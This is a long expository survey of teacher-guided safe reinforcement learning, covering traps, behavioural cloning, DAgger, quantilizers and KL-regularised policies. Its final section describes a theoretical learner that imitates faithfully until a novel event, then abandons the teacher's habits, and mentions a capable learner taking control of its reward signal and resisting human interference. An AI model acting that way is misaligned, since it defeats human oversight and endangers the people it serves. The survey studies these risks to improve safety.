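# Learning safe policies from a teacher: demonstrations, advice and intervention as protection against unsafe actions

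## What a teacher can prevent that trial and error cannot

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trying actions, receiving a number that scores the result (the reward), and adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward later. At the start it has little or no information about the task, so many of its actions are bad, and it learns to avoid them only by taking them. This is harmless in a video game, but a moving car may crash before the program has learned which actions are dangerous. Researchers have therefore developed methods that add a teacher, either a human or a trusted program, to demonstrate the task, answer the learner's questions, or take control in time to prevent harm.

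Learner drivers have the same arrangement, with a licensed driver in the next seat, and so do experimental cars. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a real car to follow a lane using images from a single camera. The driving policy started from random values, explored only on the car itself, and was rewarded for the distance travelled before the safety driver took control. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how human takeovers dominate such training at first, because the novice behaves at random, and become rarer as it learns to drive more like the human.

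### The learner driver as a decision problem

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For the driver, a state might be the car's position and speed and the positions of everything near it. The actions are movements of the wheel and pedals, and the reward could be the distance covered.

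A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a policy as the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner searches for the policy with the highest value, typically without knowing the transition probabilities in advance.

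A learner that relies on trial and error has to explore. One common method, ε-greedy, has it take the action that looks best most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. A random jerk of the wheel teaches the learner how tightly the car turns in an empty car park, but may send it over the edge on a mountain road. The probability of a random action is the same in both places. García and Fernández (2015) observed in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most exploration methods ignore risk in this way. A heavy penalty for crashing doesn't solve the problem, because the learner has to crash to receive it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made the general point in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a learner that builds no model of its surroundings will avoid a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one.

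Some errors matter far more than others. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a learner's car can be allowed to drive slowly but not to hit a pedestrian even once. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses "catastrophe" only for errors that nothing can repair, such as a crash, which a car cannot make up for however well it drives afterwards. A trap is a state from which the learner can never recover the reward it has lost.

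Regret measures the loss as the gap between what a reference policy achieves and what the learner achieves. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses the best possible policy as the reference, while Plaut and colleagues use the teacher's policy and start the teacher and learner from the same state. The usual formal test of whether a program has learned its environment is whether regret grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. A learner in a trap fails this test because it keeps losing at the same rate forever.

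### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

Suppose the learner's car comes to a fork on its first drive. One road gives a reward of 1 every minute from then on, while the other ends at a collapsed bridge and gives 0 forever. The roads look alike, and the car cannot turn back. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) describes a simpler version of this problem, in which a program's first output determines whether it goes to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0.

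No algorithm can guarantee a good outcome here. Suppose the left road is the good one in one possible world and the right road is the good one in another. The learner can observe only the same things in both worlds before it chooses, so it goes left with the same probability p in both. It ends at the bridge with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more, and in that world the expected regret over T minutes is at least T/2. Kosoy uses nearly the same pair of worlds to show that every algorithm has regret proportional to time in at least one of them.

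More computing power doesn't help, because the learner gets its first informative observation only after it has chosen. Caution helps only partly. A car that parks before the fork avoids the bridge but earns no reward, so its regret keeps growing. The learner also can't rely on parking unless somebody has told it that parking is safe, and in some places, such as a level crossing, it isn't. As Plaut and colleagues describe the general problem, any untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the learner can neither neglect it nor risk it.

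If a passenger who knows the roads tells the driver at the fork which world the car is in, the regret falls to zero. A passenger who merely guesses leaves the odds unchanged. Plaut and colleagues accept that their own method is not immune to the problem. They assume access to a teacher, and argue that this is more realistic in high-stakes work than the usual assumptions. The learner could also get outside knowledge from a written, formal specification of what to avoid. Kosoy finds human participation more attractive because what people know about a task is often complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive.

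### How the usual assumptions hide the problem

Most reinforcement learning theory does not cover cases like the collapsed bridge, because it assumes that every error is recoverable. In the simplest version of this assumption, training proceeds in episodes, and the learner returns to the start after each one. The driver can then take each road once, note the result and choose correctly from then on, so its regret stays small even though the wreck has happened. Researchers who train programs on Atari games do not mind if the program dies millions of times, as Saunders and colleagues remark, but such failures would be unacceptable on a city's roads. Kosoy adds that algorithms which achieve low regret under the assumption of recoverable errors, over a wide enough class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

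Where a good simulator exists, it may be the best option, because an agent can fail in it and start again without causing real damage. But Saunders and colleagues argue that nobody can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

The second version is ergodicity, the assumption that any state can be reached from any other by following some policy. Under this assumption, a driver who leaves the road can always get back on it. Moldovan and Abbeel objected in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place.

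A third version is harder to spot because it is part of the definition of success. A theorist can ask whether the learner does as well as possible *from its current state*, instead of comparing its whole history with the teacher's. The wrecked car at the bottom of the ravine meets this standard perfectly, because all its actions are equally worthless. Lattimore and Hutter conceded in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that a program that led itself into an inescapable "hell" state would still count as optimal by both of their definitions.

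*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies exploration in environments with traps. It considers learners whose performance approaches the best attainable from their current position in every computable environment. Such a learner must keep trying everything, because any untested course of action leads to a better reward in some computable environment. The paper uses this to prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes permanently unreachable, provided that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever. Applied to the learner's own destruction, this means that the learner ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself even if it tried.

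The theorem doesn't specify when the destruction will happen, and it applies to a learner that rules out no computable environment in advance, while a driving program needs to consider far fewer. Still, it bears directly on whether exploration can be both thorough and safe without outside knowledge. Cohen and colleagues therefore leave the exploring to a mentor.

### Three things called "safe"

Authors often mean different things when they call a learner safe. In the strict sense used by Saunders and colleagues, a learner is safe if it never takes a catastrophic action during training, and the human overseer decides what counts as catastrophic. A second sense concerns the finished policy. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists several methods that break their constraints during training but produce a policy that respects them. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against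 Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) calls the two aims "safe exploration" and "safe deployment".

*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses a third sense of safety, in which a policy is safe if it is robust to a wrongly specified reward and the side effects that follow from one. For example, a designer might reward a car for the distance it covers without accounting for cyclists.

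A car can be safe in one of these senses and unsafe in the others. It might crash forty times on a test track and then drive faultlessly. It might never crash in training because an instructor always brakes in time, but be dangerous without the instructor. Or it might always follow its designer's rules and still force cyclists off the road because no rule mentioned them.

The difference shows up in the safety guarantees that researchers have proved. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recorded whether each of several dozen algorithms has a guarantee of safety during training, after learning has converged, or not at all. One of the most popular formulations caps the expected total of a cost. Among the algorithms that solve this problem by interacting with the world, the survey lists only one, DOPE, with a guarantee that covers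 training. Where the formulation requires certain safety at every step, nearly all the listed algorithms have such a guarantee. Wachi and colleagues note that algorithms that learn only from recorded data are harmless during training because they do not interact with the world until training is finished. These algorithms may still be dangerous once deployed, and the absence of accidents in training is no evidence about that danger.

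### The classification of 2015

García and Fernández's definition of safe reinforcement learning covers both of the first two senses. They define the field as concerning problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Their survey divided the methods of the time into two branches.

In one branch, the designer changes the objective. The learner may maximise its worst outcome instead of its average one, trade average return against risk, or maximise return subject to constraints. Other methods in this branch use measures borrowed from finance, such as value-at-risk. The choice of objective can greatly affect the worst case. In an example that the survey takes from Matthias Heger, two policies have average returns of 311 and 310, apart from a small term common to both. A learner that maximises average return would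 therefore choose the first, although its worst case is 44 and the second's is 310.

In the other branch the objective stays as it was and the designer changes how the learner explores. Some methods steer exploration by a measure of risk that the learner estimates as it goes, which leaves it exposed until the estimate is good. The rest bring in outside knowledge, and here García and Fernández placed the teacher, in three roles:

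- The teacher supplies a starting point. The winner of a helicopter-hovering competition in 2009 began with neural networks that cloned error-free teacher policies and then varied them slightly.
- The teacher supplies a set of demonstrations, from which the learner derives a whole policy offline.
- The teacher gives advice during learning, either when the learner asks or when the teacher sees fit.

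The survey's reason for the third role is that a good start does not protect a learner that keeps exploring, because the learner will reach states that its initial knowledge does not cover.

The survey acknowledges that the two branches overlap, since a new objective also alters what the learner explores. They still correspond fairly well to the first two senses of "safe", because most methods that changed the objective aimed at a safe final policy, while most that changed exploration aimed at safety during learning. Kushwaha and colleagues report that the constrained objective has since become the prevalent formalism. Some later work combines the two branches, such as the method of Huang and colleagues, which uses a teacher's demonstrations to set up a worst-case objective.

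### Ways to use a teacher

A demonstration is a recorded run of the teacher's own behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) distinguish it from advice by whether the teacher carries out the task. For example, a driving instructor can demonstrate a route by driving it or give advice by saying "left here".

In a query, the learner asks the teacher to choose or show the action in the current state. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the learner decides at every step whether to query, and it sees the teacher's action only if it does. In an intervention, the teacher replaces the learner's action without being asked. Li and colleagues write the action the car executes as I·a_h + (1 − I)·a_n, where a_h is the human's action, a_n is the novice's, and I is 1 when the human takes over and 0 otherwise.

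A learner that queries its teacher must recognise when it cannot handle a situation. Intervention does not depend on the learner noticing the danger, but the teacher must be watching and react quickly enough to prevent harm.

Researchers have built on these elements, or done without them, in five main ways:

- Copy the teacher: train the learner on demonstrations to choose the action that the teacher would choose, with no reward at all.
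- Optimise while staying close: let the learner pursue a reward, but limit or penalise its departures from the teacher's behaviour.
- Infer and plan for the worst: treat the teacher's behaviour as evidence about what is good or harmful, and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward consistent with that evidence.
- Bring the teacher in while the learner acts, either through queries, for which Kosoy and Plaut and colleagues have proved regret bounds that hold even in the presence of traps, or through interventions that block a dangerous action before it takes effect.
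- Rely on constraints alone: do without a teacher and state the limits in advance, usually as a constrained MDP, which adds to the reward a separate cost signal whose expected total must stay under a set limit.

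## Copying the teacher's actions

The simplest way to use a teacher is to copy it. A learner that only repeats the teacher's actions never has to try an action to find out what happens, so it should inherit the teacher's caution even if nobody has written down what to avoid. If a driving instructor never takes a mountain bend at speed, the recordings contain no example of it for the learner to follow. Recordings can also capture intuitive skills. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, and reports that systems trained on recorded human demonstrations have solved tasks on which competing reinforcement learning methods failed.

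### Demonstrations in place of exploration

*Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) gave an early theoretical argument for this view. The best algorithms of the time, such as E³, deliberately steered a system towards states they modelled poorly. Abbeel and Ng considered this unacceptable for the autonomous helicopter they were working on. Their first crash had happened during exploration, when a human pilot moved the sticks through their extreme ranges to find the aircraft's limits and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

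In their method, the teacher first flies the helicopter through the task while the program records every state and action. The program uses these records to build a model of how the helicopter responds, computes the policy that earns the most reward in the model, and tries it on the real helicopter. If the policy does about as well as the teacher, the program stops. Otherwise it adds the failed flight to its data, improves the model and tries again, without exploring on purpose at any stage.

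The teacher's flights make the model accurate in the states the teacher visits, so the model predicts the teacher's score correctly. In the model, the new policy scores at least as well as the teacher. If it does worse in reality, the model must be wrong about some states that the policy reaches, and the failed flight supplies data about those states. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate in all the states that matter. Abbeel and Ng use this argument to prove that, with high probability, the number of rounds grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

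The theorem allows a limited number of failures and puts no limit on how bad each one may be. It also assumes that a working helicopter is available for the next round. Abbeel and Ng report that none of the many dozens of policies they flew jerked the helicopter about the way the pilot had, which is encouraging but is evidence about only one aircraft. Unlike their method, pure copying needs neither a reward nor test flights during training.

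### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning applies supervised learning to the teacher's recordings. A program learns to predict an answer, the teacher's action, from an input, the state. Training usually selects the policy π with the smallest log loss, which is the sum of −log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs of state s and action a. The log loss is large when the policy gives a low probability to an action the teacher took.

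When there are finitely many states, the learner's policy can be computed by counting the teacher's actions in each state. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses a slightly smoothed version in which the learner takes action a in state s with probability (N(s,a) + 1)/(N(s) + A). N(s) is the number of times the teacher met the state, N(s,a) is the number of times it then took the action, and A is the number of possible actions. Suppose there are four actions and the teacher braked all 96 times it met a certain state. The learner will brake there with probability 97/100. In a state the teacher never met, the formula gives each action a probability of 1/4, so the learner picks at random. A neural network would make a more educated guess, but the recordings contain no data to check it against.

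This matters because the learner's own actions determine which states it reaches next, and a small mistake can take it to a state the teacher never visited. The difference between the states seen in training and those the learner reaches when it acts is called distribution shift.

### Why errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how much damage this can do. Consider a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and a deterministic teacher, which always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε now be the learner's error rate, meaning the probability, averaged over the steps, that it would choose a different action from the teacher's in a state the teacher reaches.

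Suppose the teacher and the learner start from the same state and face the same random outcomes, so that they diverge only when their actions differ. Until then, they visit the same states, so the probability that they first diverge at step t is at most the learner's error rate at that step. These rates add up to Tε over the whole run, so the probability that the learner ever deviates is at most Tε. After deviating, it may be in unfamiliar states and, in the worst case, incur the maximum cost of 1 on every remaining step. At most T steps remain, so the expected extra cost is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

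Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, so a drive of 1,000 steps takes less than two minutes, and its error rate is 0.0001. The probability that it ever deviates from the teacher is at most 1,000 × 0.0001, or 10%. The extra cost is at most 100 units, out of a maximum possible cost of 1,000. It could reach 100 only if all the errors fell at the very start. If they are spread evenly over the drive, the same argument gives about 50.

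Real problems can come close to this limit. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using each prediction as the input for the next. After one slip, every prediction is wrong until a second slip happens to correct the sequence. With the same T and ε, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 47 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the program always received the correct previous item.

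More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. The cloned driver kept falling off no matter how many laps the human recorded, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because its teacher always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings never showed what to do right next to an obstacle.

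### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the teacher's answers in the states that the learner reaches:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task itself. In some versions, the teacher chooses the action on a fraction of the steps, and this fraction shrinks from round to round.
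3. The teacher labels every state visited in step 2 with the action it would have taken there.
4. The program adds these labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the program finally keeps the policy that does best in validation.

On the floating track, with one lap per round, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off after 15 rounds.

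The improved bound depends on u, the most that a single mistake can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner acts for t + 1 steps instead of t before the teacher takes over, it makes one more decision. That decision adds at most u, and only when the learner disagrees with the teacher. Adding up these differences over all T steps gives an extra cost of at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner visits. If the teacher can undo any mistake at a total cost of 5, the example above gives 5 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5 units, compared with 100 before.

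If the teacher can recover from errors, u stays small however long the task is, and the bound is of order Tε. But if a mistake can lead to a state from which even the teacher cannot recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again of order T²ε. DAgger therefore loses its advantage in the cases that matter most for safety.

The method also creates a danger that cloning avoids, because in step 2 a half-trained learner controls the system and the method needs its mistakes as data. Each time the kart fell, the game put it back in the middle of the track. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, observe that all earlier formal work on imitation assumed such restarts, which a real car does not get after a crash. Later variants of DAgger add rules for deciding whether the teacher or the learner should act.

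### When the length of the task stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that the T² in the bound, which had seemed a basic weakness of cloning for over a decade, need not appear if the learner minimises the log loss. This loss adds up over the steps of a run, so minimising it means finding the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable. The learner therefore estimates a distribution over whole runs, and each demonstration is one sample from it, however long it is.

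Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the result for n demonstrations and a finite set of candidate policies. The distance between the teacher's runs and the learner's shrinks in proportion to a ratio, the logarithm of the number of candidates over n, which does not include T. For a deterministic teacher, regret is at most this ratio times the largest total reward a run can earn, up to a constant. With a million candidates, the logarithm is about 14, so, ignoring constants, 1,400 demonstrations would limit regret to about 1% of the largest total reward, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

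This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, whose bound takes ε as given. A longer demonstration contains more of the teacher's decisions, and the new analysis shows that the extra decisions can lower ε enough to keep Tε, the probability of ever deviating, the same.

The result assumes realizability, meaning that the teacher's true policy is among the candidates. The total reward must also not grow with the task's length T, as when the learner earns 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. Cao and Xie (2026) note in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that if every step can earn up to 1, regret grows in proportion to T. The set of candidates must not grow too quickly either. If the learner needs a separate rule for each time step, the logarithm of the number of candidates also grows with T, and the quadratic dependence returns. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) restates the known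 result that, for such tasks with finitely many states, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner can query the teacher.

A teacher that acts partly at random is harder to copy. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) find that halving the regret takes about twice as many demonstrations if the teacher is deterministic, but about four times as many if it acts partly at random and the set of policies is general. They still conclude that imitation does not always require interaction with the world, because cloning can succeed without it.

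Sriraman and colleagues found a case in which interaction helps greatly. Their teacher follows a good policy but, with probability η at each step, takes a random action from a noise distribution instead. The learner has to match the good policy without copying these slips. If it learns only from recorded runs of T steps, the number of runs it needs grows like (1 − η)^−T. With a slip on 1% of steps and 1,000 steps per run, this factor is about 23,000, and only about one run in 23,000 contains no slip. If the learner knows the noise distribution and can ask the noisy teacher what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with T.

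In the experiments by Sriraman and colleagues on arithmetic and school mathematics problems, the interactive method also did much better than cloning when the teacher was very noisy. Wrong answers to such problems harm nobody, but using the same method on a road would again put a partly trained learner in control.

### Steering wheels and other continuous controls

All these results rely on the learner often choosing exactly the same action as the teacher. This is reasonable for moves in a board game, but not for turning a steering wheel, which has infinitely many positions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which the typical distance between the learner's action and the teacher's shrinks as data accumulates, but the probability that they differ remains 1, so ε is 1 and the bound T²ε is useless.

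Error can instead be measured as the distance between the learner's actions and the teacher's, but small errors can still grow. Simchowitz and colleagues studied systems that seem easy to control, because the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially whether the teacher is controlling the system or nobody is. The teacher is deterministic, and its actions change smoothly with the state. The learner must also be smooth, and any randomness in its actions must be the same in every state. Even so, for every algorithm that produces such a learner, there is a system where the learner's expected error when it acts for T steps is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the error achievable on the teacher's states, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

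The proof uses two possible systems, each with a teacher that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems but would imitate the teacher poorly. To imitate well, the learner has to act like one of the teachers, and its small errors will then compound in one of the two systems. In a simulation of such a system, sending random commands or none at all eventually led to smaller errors than any of the policies learned from the teacher.

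The theorem covers any method that learns only from the recordings, including one that is given the task's reward. It doesn't cover some policies already common in robotics, such as diffusion policies, whose randomness can vary from state to state, and action chunking, in which the learner commits to several actions at a time. Cloning can also work if the demonstrations are spread over enough states. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable, no method using the teacher's recordings alone can rule out exponential growth in error.

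Researchers are still investigating why chunking helps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) attributes the benefit to stability, since the learner carries out a chunk without reacting to its own small errors. The paper also studies adding noise to the teacher's actions during recording, so that the data show how to recover, and finds that repeated queries to the teacher are then unnecessary. Adding noise is safer than letting the learner take control, provided the teacher can cope with the disturbances.

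*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) suggests a different explanation, that chunking helps because the policy predicts actions from past states, rather than because it commits to a sequence. In the paper's worst case, the error of a policy that sees only the current state can grow like 2^T over T steps. With chunks of k actions, the growth is at most of order (k + 1)^(T/k). For 100 steps and chunks of 50, that is about 2,600, compared with about 10^30 without chunking. A policy that chooses one action at a time, but bases it on an earlier state, achieves the same reduction. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) proposes testing the stability explanation one state at a time by disturbing a single action by the size of the policy's usual error, replaying the remaining actions unchanged, and measuring how the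 deviation develops.

Another common approach is to round continuous actions into a finite set of bins, so that the learner can match the teacher exactly again. Cao and Xie prove that the performance loss from rounding then grows only polynomially with T if the system is stable and the policy meets a strict smoothness condition, which requires the probabilities of its actions to change gradually from state to state. They show that the loss can still grow exponentially under the more familiar kind of smoothness, in which the action itself changes gradually.

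*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses robots in which a low-level controller moves the joints to the positions that the policy outputs. The controller's stiffness and damping affect how far errors spread, so ranking controller settings by prediction error on held-out demonstrations can put them in the wrong order. A developer therefore cannot judge a cloned robot's safety from that error alone.

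### Rare disasters

Even when these bounds are small, they limit only the average cost. An average extra cost of 100 on 1,000-step drives could mean that every drive is slightly worse than the teacher's, or that one drive in ten goes as badly as possible from the first step. Because no step can cost more than 1, a fatal crash at the start of such a drive can count for no more than 1,000 steps of the worst possible driving.

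Comparing the learner with the teacher also bounds the learner's probability of causing a disaster. Suppose a deterministic teacher causes some disaster with probability p per run. The learner's run is identical to the teacher's unless the learner deviates, which happens with probability at most Tε. The learner therefore causes the disaster with probability at most p + Tε.

For a careful driver, p might be one in a million. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.100001, which allows a disaster 100,000 times as often as with the teacher. The learner may well be much safer than that, since most slips are harmless. To bring Tε down to one in a million, the learner could make only one error in a billion decisions. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion test decisions without an error, or three million complete drives, during which the teacher would be expected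 to cause three disasters.

The average error rate also doesn't show where the errors occur. Suppose black ice appears on one step in 10,000, and the learner always does the wrong thing on ice but copies the teacher perfectly everywhere else. Its error rate is then 0.0001, as in the example, and all its errors happen on ice. A careful teacher makes this harder to detect, because it avoids dangerous places and so leaves few recordings of how to behave there.

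Other measures of similarity can have the same weakness. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* bounds the clone's KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It averages the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's, weighting each action by its probability under the first distribution, so the order of the two matters. If the teacher never swerves into oncoming traffic, and the learner does so on one step in 10,000 but otherwise matches the teacher, the divergence is infinite with the learner first. It is only about 0.0001 per step with the teacher first, as in that bound, because the average then gives no weight to an action that the teacher never takes. Cohen and colleagues bound the divergence with the learner first, and with it the probability of events that the teacher makes rare, but their imitator has to ask the teacher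 for help when it is unsure.

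## Pursuing a reward while staying close to the teacher

A clone can at best drive about as well as its teacher. To drive better, the learner needs a reward that measures how well it drives, but the reward usually leaves something out. For example, a car rewarded for short journey times may learn to drive across a playground if that is the fastest route.

One compromise lets the learner pursue the reward but limits how far its behaviour may depart from the teacher's. *When to use quantilization* argues that people may forget to mention some failures when they write a reward, but shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves. For example, a teacher who never thought to forbid driving across a playground still doesn't do it. A learner that stays close to the teacher should therefore rarely do it, though how rarely depends on how the designer measures closeness.

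### Choosing at random among the teacher's better plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a simple method summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). It starts from a distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. It then ranks the actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. An action can be a complete plan for a drive. With q = 0.01, a program could draw 1,000 plans from the teacher's distribution, rank them, and pick one of the best ten at random.

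Discarding all but the top fraction q makes each remaining plan 1/q times as likely as it was under the teacher. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that plan a causes. Expected harm is the sum of c(a) weighted by each plan's probability, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the teacher's. The bound holds without anyone knowing c, so it also covers harms that the designer never thought of.

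If the teacher crashes fatally on one drive in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so on at most one in ten thousand. The rate is that high only if all the fatal plans rank in the top 1%. A program that always picked the highest-ranked plan could crash every time. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that meet the same limit on harm.

The bound gives little protection against harms that the teacher causes often. If the teacher blocks an ambulance on 1% of drives, and those are the fastest drives, the quantilizer may block one every time. MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the learner quantilizes afresh at every decision, the factors multiply. With q = 0.5 and 20 decisions, the total factor is 2²⁰, or about a million, which is enough to make the fatal crash certain. Choosing one plan for the whole drive avoids this. *Quantilal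 control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to MDPs and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so computing such a policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

### Limiting the KL divergence

A more common approach limits the KL divergence between the learner's policy π and a reference policy ρ, which for now is the teacher's own. Over complete runs x, the divergence is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/ρ(x)).

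The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and it is 0 if the policies behave identically. The learner comes first in the formula because only this order makes the divergence infinite when the learner does something the reference never does, such as swerving into oncoming traffic.

A limit on the divergence also limits the probability of a bad event. Sort all runs into those that end in a fatal crash and those that don't. Grouping runs in this way can only lower the divergence. If the reference crashes with probability b and the learner with probability p, then

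p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)) ≤ KL(π‖ρ).

If b is one in a million and the limit for the whole run is 1 nat, the learner reaches the limit at about p = 0.095, where the first term is about 1.09 and the second about −0.09. The limit therefore allows crashes to rise from one drive in a million to about 9.5% of drives. A learner could reach this figure by reproducing the teacher's rare fatal runs on 9.5% of drives and its ordinary runs on the rest.

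The same formula gives the worst case for other limits:

| KL limit for the whole run (nats) | Highest possible probability of a one-in-a-million crash |
|---|---|
| 0.00036 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 4.6 | 38% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 13.82 or more | 100% |

The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the teacher. That is much further than a learner with a limit of 1 nat can depart, yet the quantilizer keeps the probability of the crash below one in ten thousand because it caps the increase in probability for every plan. A KL limit caps only an average, so a learner can stay within it by behaving normally on most drives and still behave terribly on a few.

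Developers often use a penalty instead of a fixed limit. The learner then maximises its expected reward minus β × KL(π‖ρ), where β sets how heavily departures from the reference are penalised. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as a reference policy tilted towards high reward. In the exact solution, the probability of a run x is proportional to ρ(x)e^(r(x)/β), where r(x) is its total reward. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no run becomes more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the reference. The probability of the one-in-a-million crash can then reach about 2.2%, or 99.8% if β is 0.05. A developer who doesn't know in advance how much reward a disaster might earn will find it hard to choose β safely.

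### When the reference is only a copy of the teacher

These calculations assume that the reference policy is the teacher's. A human driver can't state the probability of every action in every situation, so developers usually train a model to imitate recordings of the teacher and use that model as the reference. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues showed in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that a learner can be close to such a model but far from the teacher.

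KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. Suppose the teacher is a coin that never lands heads, the imitation is a coin that lands heads 1% of the time, and the learner copies the imitation exactly. The divergence from the teacher to the imitation is about 0.01 nats, and from the learner to the imitation it is 0. But the divergence from the learner to the teacher is infinite, because the learner sometimes lands heads and the teacher never does. If the learner may depart from the imitation by 1 nat, it can land heads about 36% of the time.

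This matters because training an imitation controls the divergence with the teacher as the first argument, while safety depends on the divergence with the learner in that position. In a state the teacher never met, the smoothed clone described earlier gives each of four actions a probability of 1/4. A learner can therefore choose any one of them with certainty while diverging from the clone by only ln 4, or 1.4 nats, even if the teacher would never have chosen that action.

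### Why more demonstrations may not help

The main theorem in the paper by Cohen and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that enough recordings would close this gap. It concerns an idealised imitator that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the teacher chooses actions. The imitator gives a program of n bits an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ, updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the teacher, and predicts with the weighted average of all the programs. This procedure is called Solomonoff induction, and no real computer can carry it out exactly.

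Suppose that something happens for the first time, such as a traffic light showing blue. For every program that models the teacher, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until a blue light appears and then pursues the reward as effectively as it can. Both programs make the same predictions about the recordings, so the recordings don't change their relative weight. If the longer program has Δ extra bits, its weight is still at least 2^−Δ times that of the shorter one.

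Summed over all programs, the imitator's probability that the teacher now drops its habits and pursues the reward is at least 2^−Δ. A learner that does exactly this therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, and the total stays within this bound however long the learner continues. If Δ were 20, a limit of 14 nats on the divergence over the learner's whole lifetime would allow the switch, even if no human teacher would ever behave that way.

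The argument still holds with extra recordings, as long as something simple can still happen for the first time. The simplest event yet to occur does become more complex as recordings accumulate, but Cohen and colleagues proved that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. A learner with a lifetime limit on departing from the teacher can also imitate faithfully until such an event occurs, and then use up the whole limit at once.

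The danger also depends on the assumption that near-maximal reward requires unsafe behaviour. The theorem would be good news if the reward were correct. Cohen and colleagues have in mind a capable learner that could secure the highest reward forever by taking control of the reward signal and resisting human interference.

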